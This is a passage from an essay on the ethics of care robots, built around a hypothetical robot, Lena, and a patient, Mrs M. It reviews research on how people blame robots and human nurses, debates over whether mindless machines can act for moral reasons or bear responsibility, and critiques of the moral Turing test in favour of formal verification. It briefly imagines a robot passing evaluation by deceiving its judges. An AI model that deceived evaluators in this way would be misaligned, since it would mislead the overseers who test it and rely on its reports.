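A defender of the equivalence thesis could accept all this, since a human who talked to millions of people every day would have the same reasons not to lie. The thesis says that robots and humans have the same moral reasons in the same circumstances, but it is hard to say what counts as a circumstance. If being a robot counts, the thesis is trivially true, because no human is ever in a robot's circumstances. Otherwise, it is false if any reason depends on what the agent is, as Ho's human-relative reasons are meant to. A designer doesn't have to settle this, because the robot needs the same instructions either way.

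Lena's instructions could be two default rules. If Mrs M. seems to need something done against her will and a person can come in time, Lena calls that person. If nobody can, Lena acts alone only to prevent serious harm, and uses as little force as possible. A nurse alone with Mrs M. would often decide without calling anyone. Judges in a moral Turing test could therefore recognise Lena by its calls for help, and Lena would fail the test even though it acted as a robot should.

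## Do people judge robots by the same moral norms as humans?

While Ho's argument about paternalism concerns which moral reasons robots have, psychologists have studied whether ordinary people judge a robot and a human differently for the same act. In a typical experiment, each participant reads one of two versions of a short story, which differ only in whether the agent is a human or a robot. Versions are assigned at random, so a reliable difference between the two groups' verdicts probably comes from the change of agent.

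### One miner or four

The best-known experiments of this kind come from psychologist Bertram Malle, computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues, who published the first in 2015. In their story, either a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine spots a train that has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing the four miners aboard. Switching the train onto a side rail would save them but kill another miner working there.

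Participants first say whether it is morally permissible to switch the train. They then learn what the agent did and say how much blame it deserves. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) calls the first answer a norm judgement and the second a blame judgement. The two judgements can differ because blame also depends on factors such as whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and what its reasons were.

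In 2015, Malle and Scheutz's team reported that people expected robots more strongly than humans to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed robots more than humans for not doing so. The finding about norms has not held up well. In the first experiment, 73.5% of participants thought the robot could permissibly switch the train and 65.4% thought the human could, but with only 127 participants, chance could easily produce that gap. When Scheutz and Malle repeated the study in the US, the norms for robots and humans were indistinguishable.

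The finding that people blame humans and robots differently has held up better. Scheutz and Malle found this difference across a series of studies with more than 3,000 US participants, but only when the agent did not intervene. When the agent diverted the train, participants blamed humans and robots about equally.

Komatsu and colleagues then compared Japan with the US. In their second experiment, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute, which would drop a load of coal and one miner onto the track. The results cover 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. Participants rated blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible".

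| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who thought opening the chute permissible | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japanese who thought opening the chute permissible | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Average blame for opening it (both countries) | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Average blame for not opening it (both countries) | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The Americans applied the same norm to both agents, while the Japanese were more willing to let the robot intervene. In both countries, people tended to blame the robot more than the human for holding back. The gap of 9.4 points (0.36 standard deviations) is fairly small, and it was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. It rose to just under 17 points among people who had called the intervention permissible and then read that the agent held back.

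Malle and Scheutz have also reported that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, but in the table both agents got much more blame for opening the chute than for leaving it shut. A designer who wanted to minimize the blame a robot gets would have it leave the chute shut.

These figures also leave out participants who refused to judge the robot morally, for example because it only follows its program. They made up 25.1% of the Americans who read about a robot and 18.7% of the Japanese. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how people blame robots when they blame them at all. But these participants would presumably have given the robot little blame, and nobody was left out of the human group for the same reason. If they had all given it no blame, and were spread evenly across the two endings, the robot's average for holding back would fall from 23.7 to about 18.6, roughly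 halving the gap.

In other stories, people sometimes prefer a robot to save fewer people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants on rescues in which the agent has to act. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept either choice from a human lifeguard.

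Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed humans and machines equally for breaking a norm. The mine story may have produced a different result because it makes two norms conflict. People may be more ready to excuse a human than a robot for being unable to bring themselves to kill someone, but there is less to excuse when an agent plainly breaks a rule.

### Forcing medicine on a patient

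In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied a case much closer to Mrs M.'s. In a story set in 2035, a patient refuses a medicine. The doctor has told the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. But the nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse then either gives it by force or respects the refusal.

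The team first read the version with a robot that uses force to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, they disagreed about which was worse. Some thought a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said one could at least ask a human nurse for an explanation, and the nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant.

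Four experiments followed. Participants rated the nurse's decision from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The table shows how much lower they rated the robot than the human when both used force.

| Participants | What else varied | Robot's rating below the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 | Competent or incompetent nurse | 0.58 (competent), 0.68 (incompetent) |
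| 267 | Patient lives or dies the next day | 0.56 (lives), 0.70 (dies) |
| 500 | Human or AI doctor | About 0.7 |

(For the last experiment, Laakasuo and colleagues report 1.44, but their test statistic and sample size suggest that this adds together the differences for the two kinds of doctor.)

People object more when a robot nurse overrides a patient's refusal of medication than when a human nurse does. They did not object more to robots in general, because robots and humans mostly got similar ratings when the nurse respected the refusal. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* summarises the research as showing that people accept human nurses who force medication but do not extend this trust to robots. This is too strong, because participants in the second experiment also preferred a competent human nurse to respect the refusal.

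It is harder to say whether obedience matters, because the nurse who uses force always obeys the doctor and the nurse who respects the refusal always disobeys. People may have approved of the nurse respecting the patient's refusal, disobeying the doctor, or both. To separate the two, researchers would need a story in which the doctor tells the nurse to leave the patient alone and the nurse forces the patient to take the medicine anyway.

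Two results suggest that obedience matters a little in its own right. Participants approved more of respecting the same refusal when the order came from an AI doctor than when it came from a human one. They also rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for following the order than for defying it. They did not do the same for an incompetent robot, although one might expect them to want a faulty machine to defer to a doctor.

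The medicine in the story is useful but not essential, and nothing suggests that the patient is confused. The experiments therefore don't show what people would want from Lena when Mrs M. has a fever. They also aren't evidence against a robot that, like the Andersons' medication reminder, can only notify somebody.

### Minds, faces and roles

One explanation is that people think robots lack the kind of mind that moral decisions require. In the nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, people did not want machines to make such decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* objects that a general aversion should lower the ratings of everything a robot decides, whereas the nursing robot lost approval only when it used force. But Bigman and Gray measured whether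 people wanted machines to make the decisions, not how people rated the decisions themselves. Someone can object to a robot making a decision and still approve of what it decided.

Beliefs about minds might also change what people pay attention to. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, the patient's death should have lowered the robot nurse's ratings more than the human's. It lowered both, and the difference between the two drops was too small to distinguish from chance, though with 267 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

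The Japanese results also fit this explanation poorly. Japanese participants thought robots more capable of feeling, remembering and controlling themselves than American participants did, but the extra blame for inaction appeared in both countries. Japanese participants also trusted the robot more, so the blame is less likely to come from unease about an unfamiliar technology. Laakasuo and colleagues think that generations more used to science fiction may adjust to moral robots more easily, but establishing this would take studies over many years.

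A robot's appearance affects moral judgments in some experiments, but not consistently. Malle and Scheutz ran three studies on this in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. According to the summary of this research in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed humans, humanoid robots and AIs without bodies more for acting than for not acting, while they blamed only mechanical-looking robots more for not acting. On this evidence, a humanlike body makes people judge a robot as they would a human. But Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions* reports that a Finnish team found people thought a decision less ethical when it came from a humanoid robot than when a human or a traditional-looking robot made the same one. In the chute experiment, how much people blamed the robot was unrelated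 to the kind they had imagined.

People may also judge humans and robots differently because they see humans as having social roles that justify what they do. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) compared human and machine decisions about a lethal military strike, and attributed the differences in blame to people seeing machines as less embedded in social structures. People blame a human pilot who cancels a strike for defying the chain of command, but they blame an AI less for the same choice. Laakasuo and colleagues note that the difference shrinks when neither agent in the story has to follow superiors' orders, which is good evidence for this explanation in the military case.

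It explains the nursing results less well, because people did not generally think less of the human nurse for disobeying. They may think that questioning a doctor is part of a nurse's job. They may also think that forcing treatment on someone requires authority that a nurse has and a robot lacks. That would explain the lower ratings for the robot that used force, but the experiments did not test this.

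The care-home residents' comments suggest another difference, that people can ask a human nurse for reasons. In a 2025 paper on euthanasia, Laakasuo and another team found that people disapproved of AI decisions more than human ones partly because they thought AI was incompetent and could not explain itself well. The difference in disapproval also depended on how automated the decision was and on the patient's autonomy, which existing theories had not predicted. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon counts more than 20 studies across that paper and a new one by Malle's team on the trolley problem, and concludes that a satisfying theory will require a lot of work.

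### What should designers do with public opinion?

Scheutz and Malle argue that researchers need to find out what ordinary people expect of robots that will face moral dilemmas. But people's disapproval of an act does not settle whether it is wrong. Just over half of the Americans in the chute experiment thought it permissible for the robot to kill one miner to save four. If a few dozen more had said no, the miner's claim not to be dropped onto a railway line would have been just as strong.

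An opinion is more useful when we know the reasons for it. If people object to a robot using force because nobody can ask it why, they have identified a real defect, since a patient who can question a nurse may discover that the order was a mistake. The designers could respond by having Lena explain the order and connect Mrs M. to whoever gave it. That would meet the objection, but it would not show that Lena may then use force.

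If people think less of a decision because the robot that made it has a humanlike face, the designers have a reason to change the face but not the decision.

Blame can be an especially poor guide. Bonnefon describes research by Arnestad and colleagues on self-driving cars that let a human take over. After a crash, people blame the machine less because a human had the option to take over, even when nobody could have done so in time. A manufacturer could exploit this mistake by fitting a useless override and letting drivers take the blame.

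People's opinions of a robot can affect their care even when those opinions are mistaken. One 91-year-old woman told the interviewer that she would want a person behind the robot before she started "living by what the robot instructs". If residents like her stop telling a robot about their symptoms because they fear it will use force, they will get worse care. The hospital could first try to correct the fear by telling them what the robot will and won't do. If that fails, the hospital has a reason to keep the robot away from those residents.

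Telling people what a robot will do also creates expectations. Suppose a manufacturer sells Lena as a robot that reminds people to take their tablets, and Mrs M. lets it into her home on that understanding. If Lena then holds her down, Mrs M. has grounds to complain about the broken understanding as well as the force. Her expectation counts because the manufacturer encouraged it and she relied on it. It would count even if most people surveyed thought such robots should use force.

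A hospital should not remove a nurse because patients are prejudiced against the nurse's race, since that would wrong the nurse. A robot without a mind cannot be wronged in this way, so the hospital can usually give a patient who dislikes robots a human carer without asking whether the dislike is reasonable. But it should not withdraw the robot from everyone because most patients dislike it. Some older people prefer a robot's help with bathing and would lose some dignity if the hospital withdrew it to satisfy other patients.

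Designers should not rely on their own moral tastes either. Bonnefon reports that Purcell and colleagues found that people who build AI tend to favour different moral values for machines than the general public does, because the workforce is so homogeneous. Designers can learn from a survey that an assumption they all share is unusual, but they would still have to ask which side has the better reasons. On whether Lena may force a tablet on Mrs M., the 30 people in Finnish care homes probably deserve more attention than a larger number of online volunteers, because they are the ones who might have to live with the robot.

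## Does a robot need a mind to act for moral reasons?

Some of the Finnish care-home residents thought that a human nurse who forced medicine on a patient would be worse than a robot that did the same, because the human would know what they were doing. Philosophers who agree that robots don't know what they are doing have drawn at least three conclusions:

- A mindless robot cannot do what is right.
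- It can do what is right, but not for the right reasons.
- It can do what is right, but cannot be responsible for it.

These limits would affect a designer differently. If robots could not do what is right, nobody could build Lena to treat Mrs M. properly. If they could do what is right, but not for the right reasons, Mrs M. might still get exactly the care she should. If they could not be responsible for what they do, someone else would have to be responsible for that care.

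In this debate, having a mind usually means having phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. For example, an injury hurts it and does not merely set off a reaction. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, contrasts this with access consciousness, which a system has if one part of it can use the information in another, for instance in memory or reasoning. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the dispute is about whether it also needs phenomenal consciousness.

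### Can a mindless robot do what is right?

Watkins, in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, describes a standard picture on which normative reasons apply only to agents. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves start from a similar idea and reach a surprising conclusion. According to the abstract of their chapter *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, they argue roughly as follows:

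1. Robots that are not phenomenally conscious probably lack the mental capacities that agency requires.
2. Deontological requirements, such as a duty not to deceive, apply only to moral agents.
3. So these requirements do not apply to robots, which should be consequentialists even if consequentialism is false.

On this argument, Lena would break no duty by crushing the tablet into Mrs M.'s yoghurt. But Mrs M. would still have a complaint against whoever arranged for her to swallow a drug she had refused, and it makes little difference to her whether they used a nurse or a robot. Talbot and colleagues allow for this, adding that it may not be permissible to create consequentialist robots. A designer who accepts all their premises can therefore still build a Lena that doesn't hide tablets, treating the rule as a duty on her builders rather than on her.

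An earlier argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would be more damaging if it worked. They published it in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets it out in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify that judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
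2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So machines cannot exercise it.

Purves and colleagues support the second premise by citing the philosopher John McDowell, who held that applying even the subtlest moral code mechanically will sometimes give a verdict that seems wrong. For example, Lena's rule to put the tablet away after a refusal fails when Mrs M. has a fever. An exception for fevers fails if she refused the same medicine in writing last week, when her mind was clear, and a further exception for such written refusals will fail in some other case.

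The first premise is the weak one. Philosophical Disquisitions suggested in 2015 that machine learning might get round it, because a program can infer how to act from sample cases without anyone stating the principles. Language models now do this. When a model concludes that a delirious patient's "no" may not be a real refusal, it isn't applying a list of moral principles that somebody wrote. Its program has exact instructions, but these specify how to process numbers, not what counts as cruelty. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes Purves and colleagues' own definition of a codifiable morality as one that universal rules could capture so that a morally uneducated person could apply them in any situation. The billions of numbers inside a language model are not rules that such a person could apply.

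This does not settle how good the model's judgement is, and the second premise is still a warning to designers who rely on explicit rules alone. But the argument is about how people program machines, and Semler points out that such a problem is not about consciousness.

### Do robots act for reasons?

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which they do it. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping explains your absence, but you didn't choose to stay away because of it. If you see a doctor because you keep oversleeping, you are acting on that consideration. A robot's program and surroundings explain why it behaves as it does. Sandis asks whether it can also act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

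When Lena misses the eight o'clock dose because its wheel has caught on a rug, the rug is only a reason why it missed the dose. A Lena that puts the tablet away because its program contains the rule "if Mrs M. refuses, put the tablet away" is harder to classify, since Mrs M.'s refusal both triggers the rule and justifies the act. The robot that learns reasons from a judge's corrections comes closer still to acting for a reason, because it stores a fact as a reason and ranks it against others. Whether it takes that fact to favour the action depends on what "taking" requires.

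Purves and colleagues think that acting for moral reasons requires an attitude that no machine has. On one account they mention, taking something as a reason means having something like a belief that it counts in favour of acting. On another, the consideration must seem salient to you when you think about the action. They deny that artificial intelligence can have either attitude.

Semler disagrees about beliefs, because most theories of belief don't mention feelings. People still believe that Switzerland is a country when they are thinking about something else, and believing it doesn't feel like anything. Many theories of desire likewise define a desire by its role in producing action. So if a robot has a state that works as a belief that helping a stranger is right, and another that works as a desire to do what is right, and these lead it to help, Semler holds that it has acted for a moral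 reason. Semler doesn't claim that anyone has built such a robot. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as made up of several abilities, including acting for reasons and long-term planning. A machine could then be strong in one and weak in another, and we could ask about its reasons without first deciding whether it is an agent.

### Does a moral reason have to be felt?

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. As Semler presents it, Véliz's argument depends on these premises:

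1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and govern itself by them.
2. Doing so takes some experience of pleasure and pain, because that experience is how we grasp what our actions do to others and why we care.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.

Véliz thinks that an agent without any sense of what pain is could not feel the pull of a moral reason. Véliz doesn't require the agent to have felt every kind of pain, since a person who has never broken a leg can sympathise with someone who has.

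Kenneth Himma had made a related case in 2009. Semler describes Himma as holding that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If moral agents must be able to deliberate about what they ought to do and understand moral rules, an unconscious robot could not be one, however well it behaved. This does not exclude machines for ever, since Himma allows that a sufficiently sophisticated one could be conscious. (Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, read Himma differently, as someone who separates moral agency from responsibility and requires consciousness at most for responsibility.)

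Semler replies by asking what each capacity is for. Responding to moral reasons involves noticing morally relevant facts, giving them weight and changing one's decision accordingly. A robot could tell from a description, or from measurements of the nervous system, that someone is in pain. It could treat the pain as counting against an action, and act differently if the pain were absent. It would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks that is enough to know one's obligations.

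Semler's account of moral understanding borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and apply it to a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. Semler adds that feeling often matters less to moral understanding than we suppose. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

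The octopus example is weaker than it looks, because everyone who understands the wrong has felt some pain of their own, which is all Véliz requires. Semler admits that the claim about beings with no consciousness at all is partly speculative, since there are none with moral understanding to examine. Semler still argues that defenders of the requirement must explain why a little first-hand pain would enable someone to understand all of morality. That demand is fair, since having stubbed my toe does little to help me understand why it is wrong to read Mrs M.'s letters.

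Semler accepts that feelings help people to spot moral problems and to act quickly. A nurse who winces when a patient does can detect pain quickly and with little effort, though fear and self-interest can also lead the nurse astray. However this dispute is resolved, the designers of a robot that doesn't wince have to give it another way to detect pain.

### Does it matter if the right reasons are missing?

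Purves and colleagues argue that machines never act for moral reasons, and that this gives us a strong pro tanto reason not to let them make life-or-death decisions in war, even if they choose as well as people do. They appeal to our unease about certain human soldiers. One enlists because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but he obeys every law of war. Another is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. If we object to sending these soldiers even though they attack only legitimate targets, they argue, we should also object to sending a machine.

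The two cases don't support the conclusion equally. The racist soldier is repellent because of his hatred, and a machine has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one. The sociopath is more like the machine, but much of our unease about him is probably worry about how he will behave when nobody is watching. Once we stipulate that he will always behave well, it is less clear that we would still feel anything except pity or distaste.

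Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who picks an illegitimate target in 20% of attacks, because he is slow and makes mistakes about the facts. A machine with no moral judgement does so in 5%. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would attack 15 more illegitimate targets than the machine. Motives would have to matter a great deal to justify sending him.

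In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) tries to refute Purves and colleagues' objection with an imaginary war. Two countries agree to settle their conflict by sending only machines to fight in an area without civilians. No person gets hurt, yet Madock thinks Purves and colleagues would have to condemn this war because the machines don't act for moral reasons. But they would not have to condemn it, because their objection concerns decisions about life and death, and these machines destroy only one another.

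Kant distinguished an action's moral worth from its conformity to duty. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation deserves no moral credit, but he has given the customer everything she was owed. If Lena's good behaviour is like the shopkeeper's, Mrs M. has also received everything she was owed. Lena's lack of moral reasons would matter to Mrs M. only if it affected whether Lena's actions were permissible.

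### Do intentions affect what is permissible?

According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, an agent's intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. On this view, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, although it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. In the traditional version, the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to it, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

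Philosophers often illustrate this with two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill some civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to terrify the rest into surrender. The doctrine can permit the first raid while forbidding the second. Similarly, suppose a dose of morphine will relieve a dying patient's pain but may shorten her life. The doctrine allows a nurse to give it to relieve the pain, but not to end the pain by killing the patient.

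The doctrine seems to apply only to robots that have intentions, but Semler notes that intending something does not require consciousness if it is a matter of having a plan. We can then ask whether the harm is a step in the robot's plan. Suppose the patient survives the dose and is comfortable. A robot that planned to relieve her pain has finished, while one that gave the same dose to kill her has failed and may look for another way to do it.

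This test separates two of the robots on bridges. A robot that pushes past a bystander to reach a drowning person doesn't need the bystander to fall in, and would do just as well if the bystander stepped aside. A robot that pushes people in to collect a reward for rescuing them does need them to fall in. Some defenders of the doctrine would say that the first robot's push is too closely tied to the harm for the harm to be a side effect. Even if the harm is a side effect, the doctrine does not automatically permit the push, because swapping one drowning for another does not do enough good to justify it.

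Other philosophers, including Judith Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, deny that intentions normally determine whether an act is permissible. A doctor deciding whether she may give morphine should consider the patient's pain, the patient's wishes and the alternatives. It would be odd for her to examine her own motives instead, and odder still if she had to leave the patient in agony until a colleague with purer motives arrived. On this view, we may blame the doctor for a bad intention, or refuse to let her near other patients, but the dose was permissible if the facts about the patient justified it.

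The objection to the doctrine is convincing in the morphine case. It also partly explains the bombers, because the real prospect of destroying a factory is a reason for the first raid but not for the second, whatever either pilot intends. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a robot's lack of motives normally makes no difference to what it may do. Even if the doctrine is false, designers should still forbid plans that use harm to a person as a means, because a planner will keep selecting actions that cause harm if harm helps it reach its goal.

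Discrimination is harder for this view, and Scanlon allows exceptions. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race wrongs her, even if a fair employer could have chosen someone else. Similarly, a ward robot that answers call bells might rank patients lower if they speak poor English. It might then go first to a fluent English speaker who happens to be in greater danger, as a fair nurse would. The robot has no contempt for the other patient, but she can still complain that the hospital used a procedure that counted her English against her. Her complaint concerns the reason why the robot ranked her lower, in Sandis's sense, and it holds whether or not there was a reason for which the robot acted.

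### Robots that borrow their verdicts

Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine, whose makers record human moral decisions over hundreds of years, along with the facts of each situation. When the machine faces a choice, it searches for a recorded situation that is the same in all relevant respects and does what the human did. Gudmunsen argues that the machine needs no consciousness, emotions or code of principles to respond adequately to moral reasons, because moral reasons depend on the facts, and the machine acts on the same facts in the same way as a person who responded to those reasons.

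In Gudmunsen's example, a machine negotiating with a hostage-taker begins by copying a cautious negotiator. When the hostage-taker refuses to surrender, the facts change, and the closest match is now an aggressive negotiator who planned to storm the building. Gudmunsen concedes that the machine might seem erratic but denies that it would be morally incompetent. However, a cautious plan and an assault can each make sense on their own and still be disastrous for the hostages when combined.

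The words "relevantly identical" raise a deeper difficulty. No two situations match in every detail, so someone must decide which differences matter. It takes moral judgement to decide, for example, whether a patient who says no through tears is relevantly identical to one who says it calmly. Gudmunsen acknowledges that the makers would have to settle such questions, but then the machine is not evidence that one can do without the judgement that Purves and colleagues were asking about.

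One could also doubt that the machine itself responds to moral reasons. Suppose the recorded human was a nurse who accepted a refusal only because her shift was ending. The machine puts the tablet away too, but neither has responded to the refusal. Gudmunsen answers a similar doubt by arguing that a person's response can still be their own when they rely on a tool, such as a calculator. That works if the person knows what the calculation is for, but the machine has no grasp of morality apart from its tool, and Gudmunsen calls it "morally blind".

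Gudmunsen's own worry is about responsibility. To defer morally is to treat someone else's verdict as settling a moral question. In an example from Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder about it. A reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this without thinking further. Many philosophers find something amiss here, and they explain it in different ways:

- Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she may not see that the same goes for chicken.
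- She can't easily tell who is a reliable moral authority.
- Her belief doesn't express her own character and values, so she is not autonomous in holding it.

Gudmunsen thinks the Moral Decision Machine acts well enough and has good grounds to defer to people, and that its only problem is the loss of autonomy. If deference undermines autonomy, and responsibility requires autonomy, the machine cannot be responsible for what it does. The same may be true of programs that learn from human feedback or human writing, which would include the Andersons' medication reminder, the robot that takes a judge's corrections, and any version of Lena that uses a language model.

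Children also take their first moral beliefs from other people, and few philosophers object, presumably because children later learn to question them. Designers might not want Lena to do the same, since a robot with moral convictions of its own could decide that patients' refusals are given too much weight. The Andersons want machines to act only where ethicists agree, so they intend machines to defer. Deferring may mean that Lena isn't responsible for what it does, but Mrs M. doesn't need it to be as long as a person is.

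### Can a robot be responsible?

Robert Sparrow argues that there may be no one to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. As Madock explains, Sparrow considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they don't control what an autonomous system does. The commanding officer doesn't control it either. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because we can hold an agent responsible only if we can punish it, and punishment must make the agent suffer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) defends the use of such weapons partly by denying that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

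Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that some robots could be responsible in a limited sense. Suppose you break a promise to help a friend move because you want to watch the end of a match. Your friend's resentment hurts, and next time you turn up. Breaking the promise was wrong for reasons other than that hurt, and your friend can't tell whether you now keep promises because you should or because you dislike being resented. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame respond to and train only reliable conduct, and that anyone who can reliably follow moral norms is responsible. Humans need to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to follow norms reliably, but a robot doesn't, because its designers can make it follow them.

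Responsibility may still depend on motives even though we can't see them. We can't see most illnesses either, but we infer them from symptoms. The account also has odd results. Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, even though we treat them as responsible. A lifelong swindler would then escape responsibility because he swindled so consistently, and a hospital could hold a robot responsible only if the robot hardly ever did anything wrong.

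Gogoshin admits that robots cannot feel guilt or receive forgiveness, but distinguishes being responsible from being a suitable target of blame. Daniel Tigard, whose view Gogoshin summarises, divides responsibility further into having a character that one's acts reveal, having regard for others, and making evaluative judgements that one can answer for. A robot might qualify in one respect and not in the others. If Lena can report which rule it applied, it is answerable in a limited sense, even though it has no regard for Mrs M.

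Blame also does some things for us that don't depend on the wrongdoer's feelings. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot has to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them appropriately, because it will make mistakes. If a daughter tells Lena that it should never have woken her mother for a vitamin pill, Lena can record the complaint and stop waking her for vitamins. That may be most of what the daughter wants, but it would not be nearly enough if Lena had given her mother another patient's heart medicine.

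Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of what makes something a moral agent with the question of how far, and in what ways, machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility. They think the dispute between those who require consciousness and functionalists such as Floridi and Sanders is conceptually confused and of little help to people who must decide what to do with actual machines. Stenseke has since proposed a theory that bridges the capacity-based and practice-based approaches.

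Some link of that kind is necessary, because a machine's capacities limit which practices make sense for it. Demanding an apology, for example, is pointless if the machine cannot feel regret. But a hospital can check most of the capacities that matter to it, such as whether Lena can identify the facts it acted on and whether a correction changes what it does next. The hospital can rely on Lena's record when investigating a wrong dose, and can name in advance the people who will answer for such an error. Mrs M.'s family can then ask who allowed the robot to decide, even if those people say the decision was the robot's.

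## Can a robot's behaviour show that it will act rightly in new situations?

A hospital can test Lena in only a limited number of situations before trusting the robot with Mrs M. Two robots that act the same way in all of those situations can still act differently in the next one.

Suppose visitors sometimes ask Lena, a hospital robot, for the results of Mrs M.'s blood tests. A consent-rule version of Lena tells a visitor only if Mrs M. has agreed that this visitor may know. A family-rule version tells only visitors who are relatives. The hospital tries out both on 200 visits. Mrs M. has agreed that all her relatives may know, and nobody else, so both versions do the right thing every time. Then she quarrels with her son and tells Lena not to discuss her health with him. The next time he asks, the family-rule version still gives him the results, while the consent-rule version does not.

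Another 200 visits of the same kind would not have revealed the difference between the two versions. This is a practical objection to judging robots by their behaviour, and it does not depend on whether robots have minds, since neither version needs one.

### The case against the moral Turing test

People often judge one another on little evidence, as when a ward manager hires a nurse after an hour's conversation, and this usually works. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that Descartes thought using words appropriately was the only reliable outward sign of thought. He believed that no machine could do so across the endless variety of situations that people can respond to. Language models have weakened the link between using words well and thinking, so an hour of good conversation is poorer evidence about a machine's other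 abilities than about a nurse's.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the idea of approving a machine because judges cannot tell its moral performance from a human's. They think imitation is the wrong basis for a test, even if the judges consider actions as well as talk. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, as the family-rule Lena might by telling them movingly that it would never betray a patient's confidence. A machine could also pass with inadequate reasoning, or while doing worse than it could. For example, a robot that can check a patient's current wishes instantly might instead rely on last month's note, as a busy nurse might. Judges would find it hard to tell the robot from the nurse, but the robot still ought to have checked.

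Failing a Moral Turing Test also shows little about how a machine will act. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a language model failed because people could tell its moral evaluations from human ones, even though they rated its answers as better. The difference in ratings was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention.

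Bohn defends only the claim that passing the test is enough to show that an AI can act morally. An AI that fails might still be able to. This deals with the model whose answers were too good, but both versions of Lena could still pass. Bohn could say that both acted morally during the test, which may be true, but the hospital wants to know what Lena will do next week.

### Proving what a robot will do

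Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. Designers would make the robot's decision process transparent and represent its norms explicitly, so that someone can check how it will decide. Anyone who can read the program can tell the consent rule from the family rule. For longer programs, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a stated requirement. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to do this for their rescue robot.

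Suppose that when a visitor arrives, Lena asks Mrs M. whether it may discuss her results with them, and records the answer. If the visitor later asks for the results, Lena gives them if the record says yes. The requirement is that Lena never gives a visitor the results unless Mrs M. agrees at that moment. Four yes-or-no facts describe the situation: whether the visitor is there, whether Mrs M. agrees now, whether the record says that she agrees, and whether the visitor has asked. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The model checker follows every possible step between them and finds a sequence that violates the requirement:

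1. The visitor arrives and Mrs M. agrees.
2. Lena records a yes.
3. Mrs M. changes her mind.
4. The visitor asks, and Lena gives the results.

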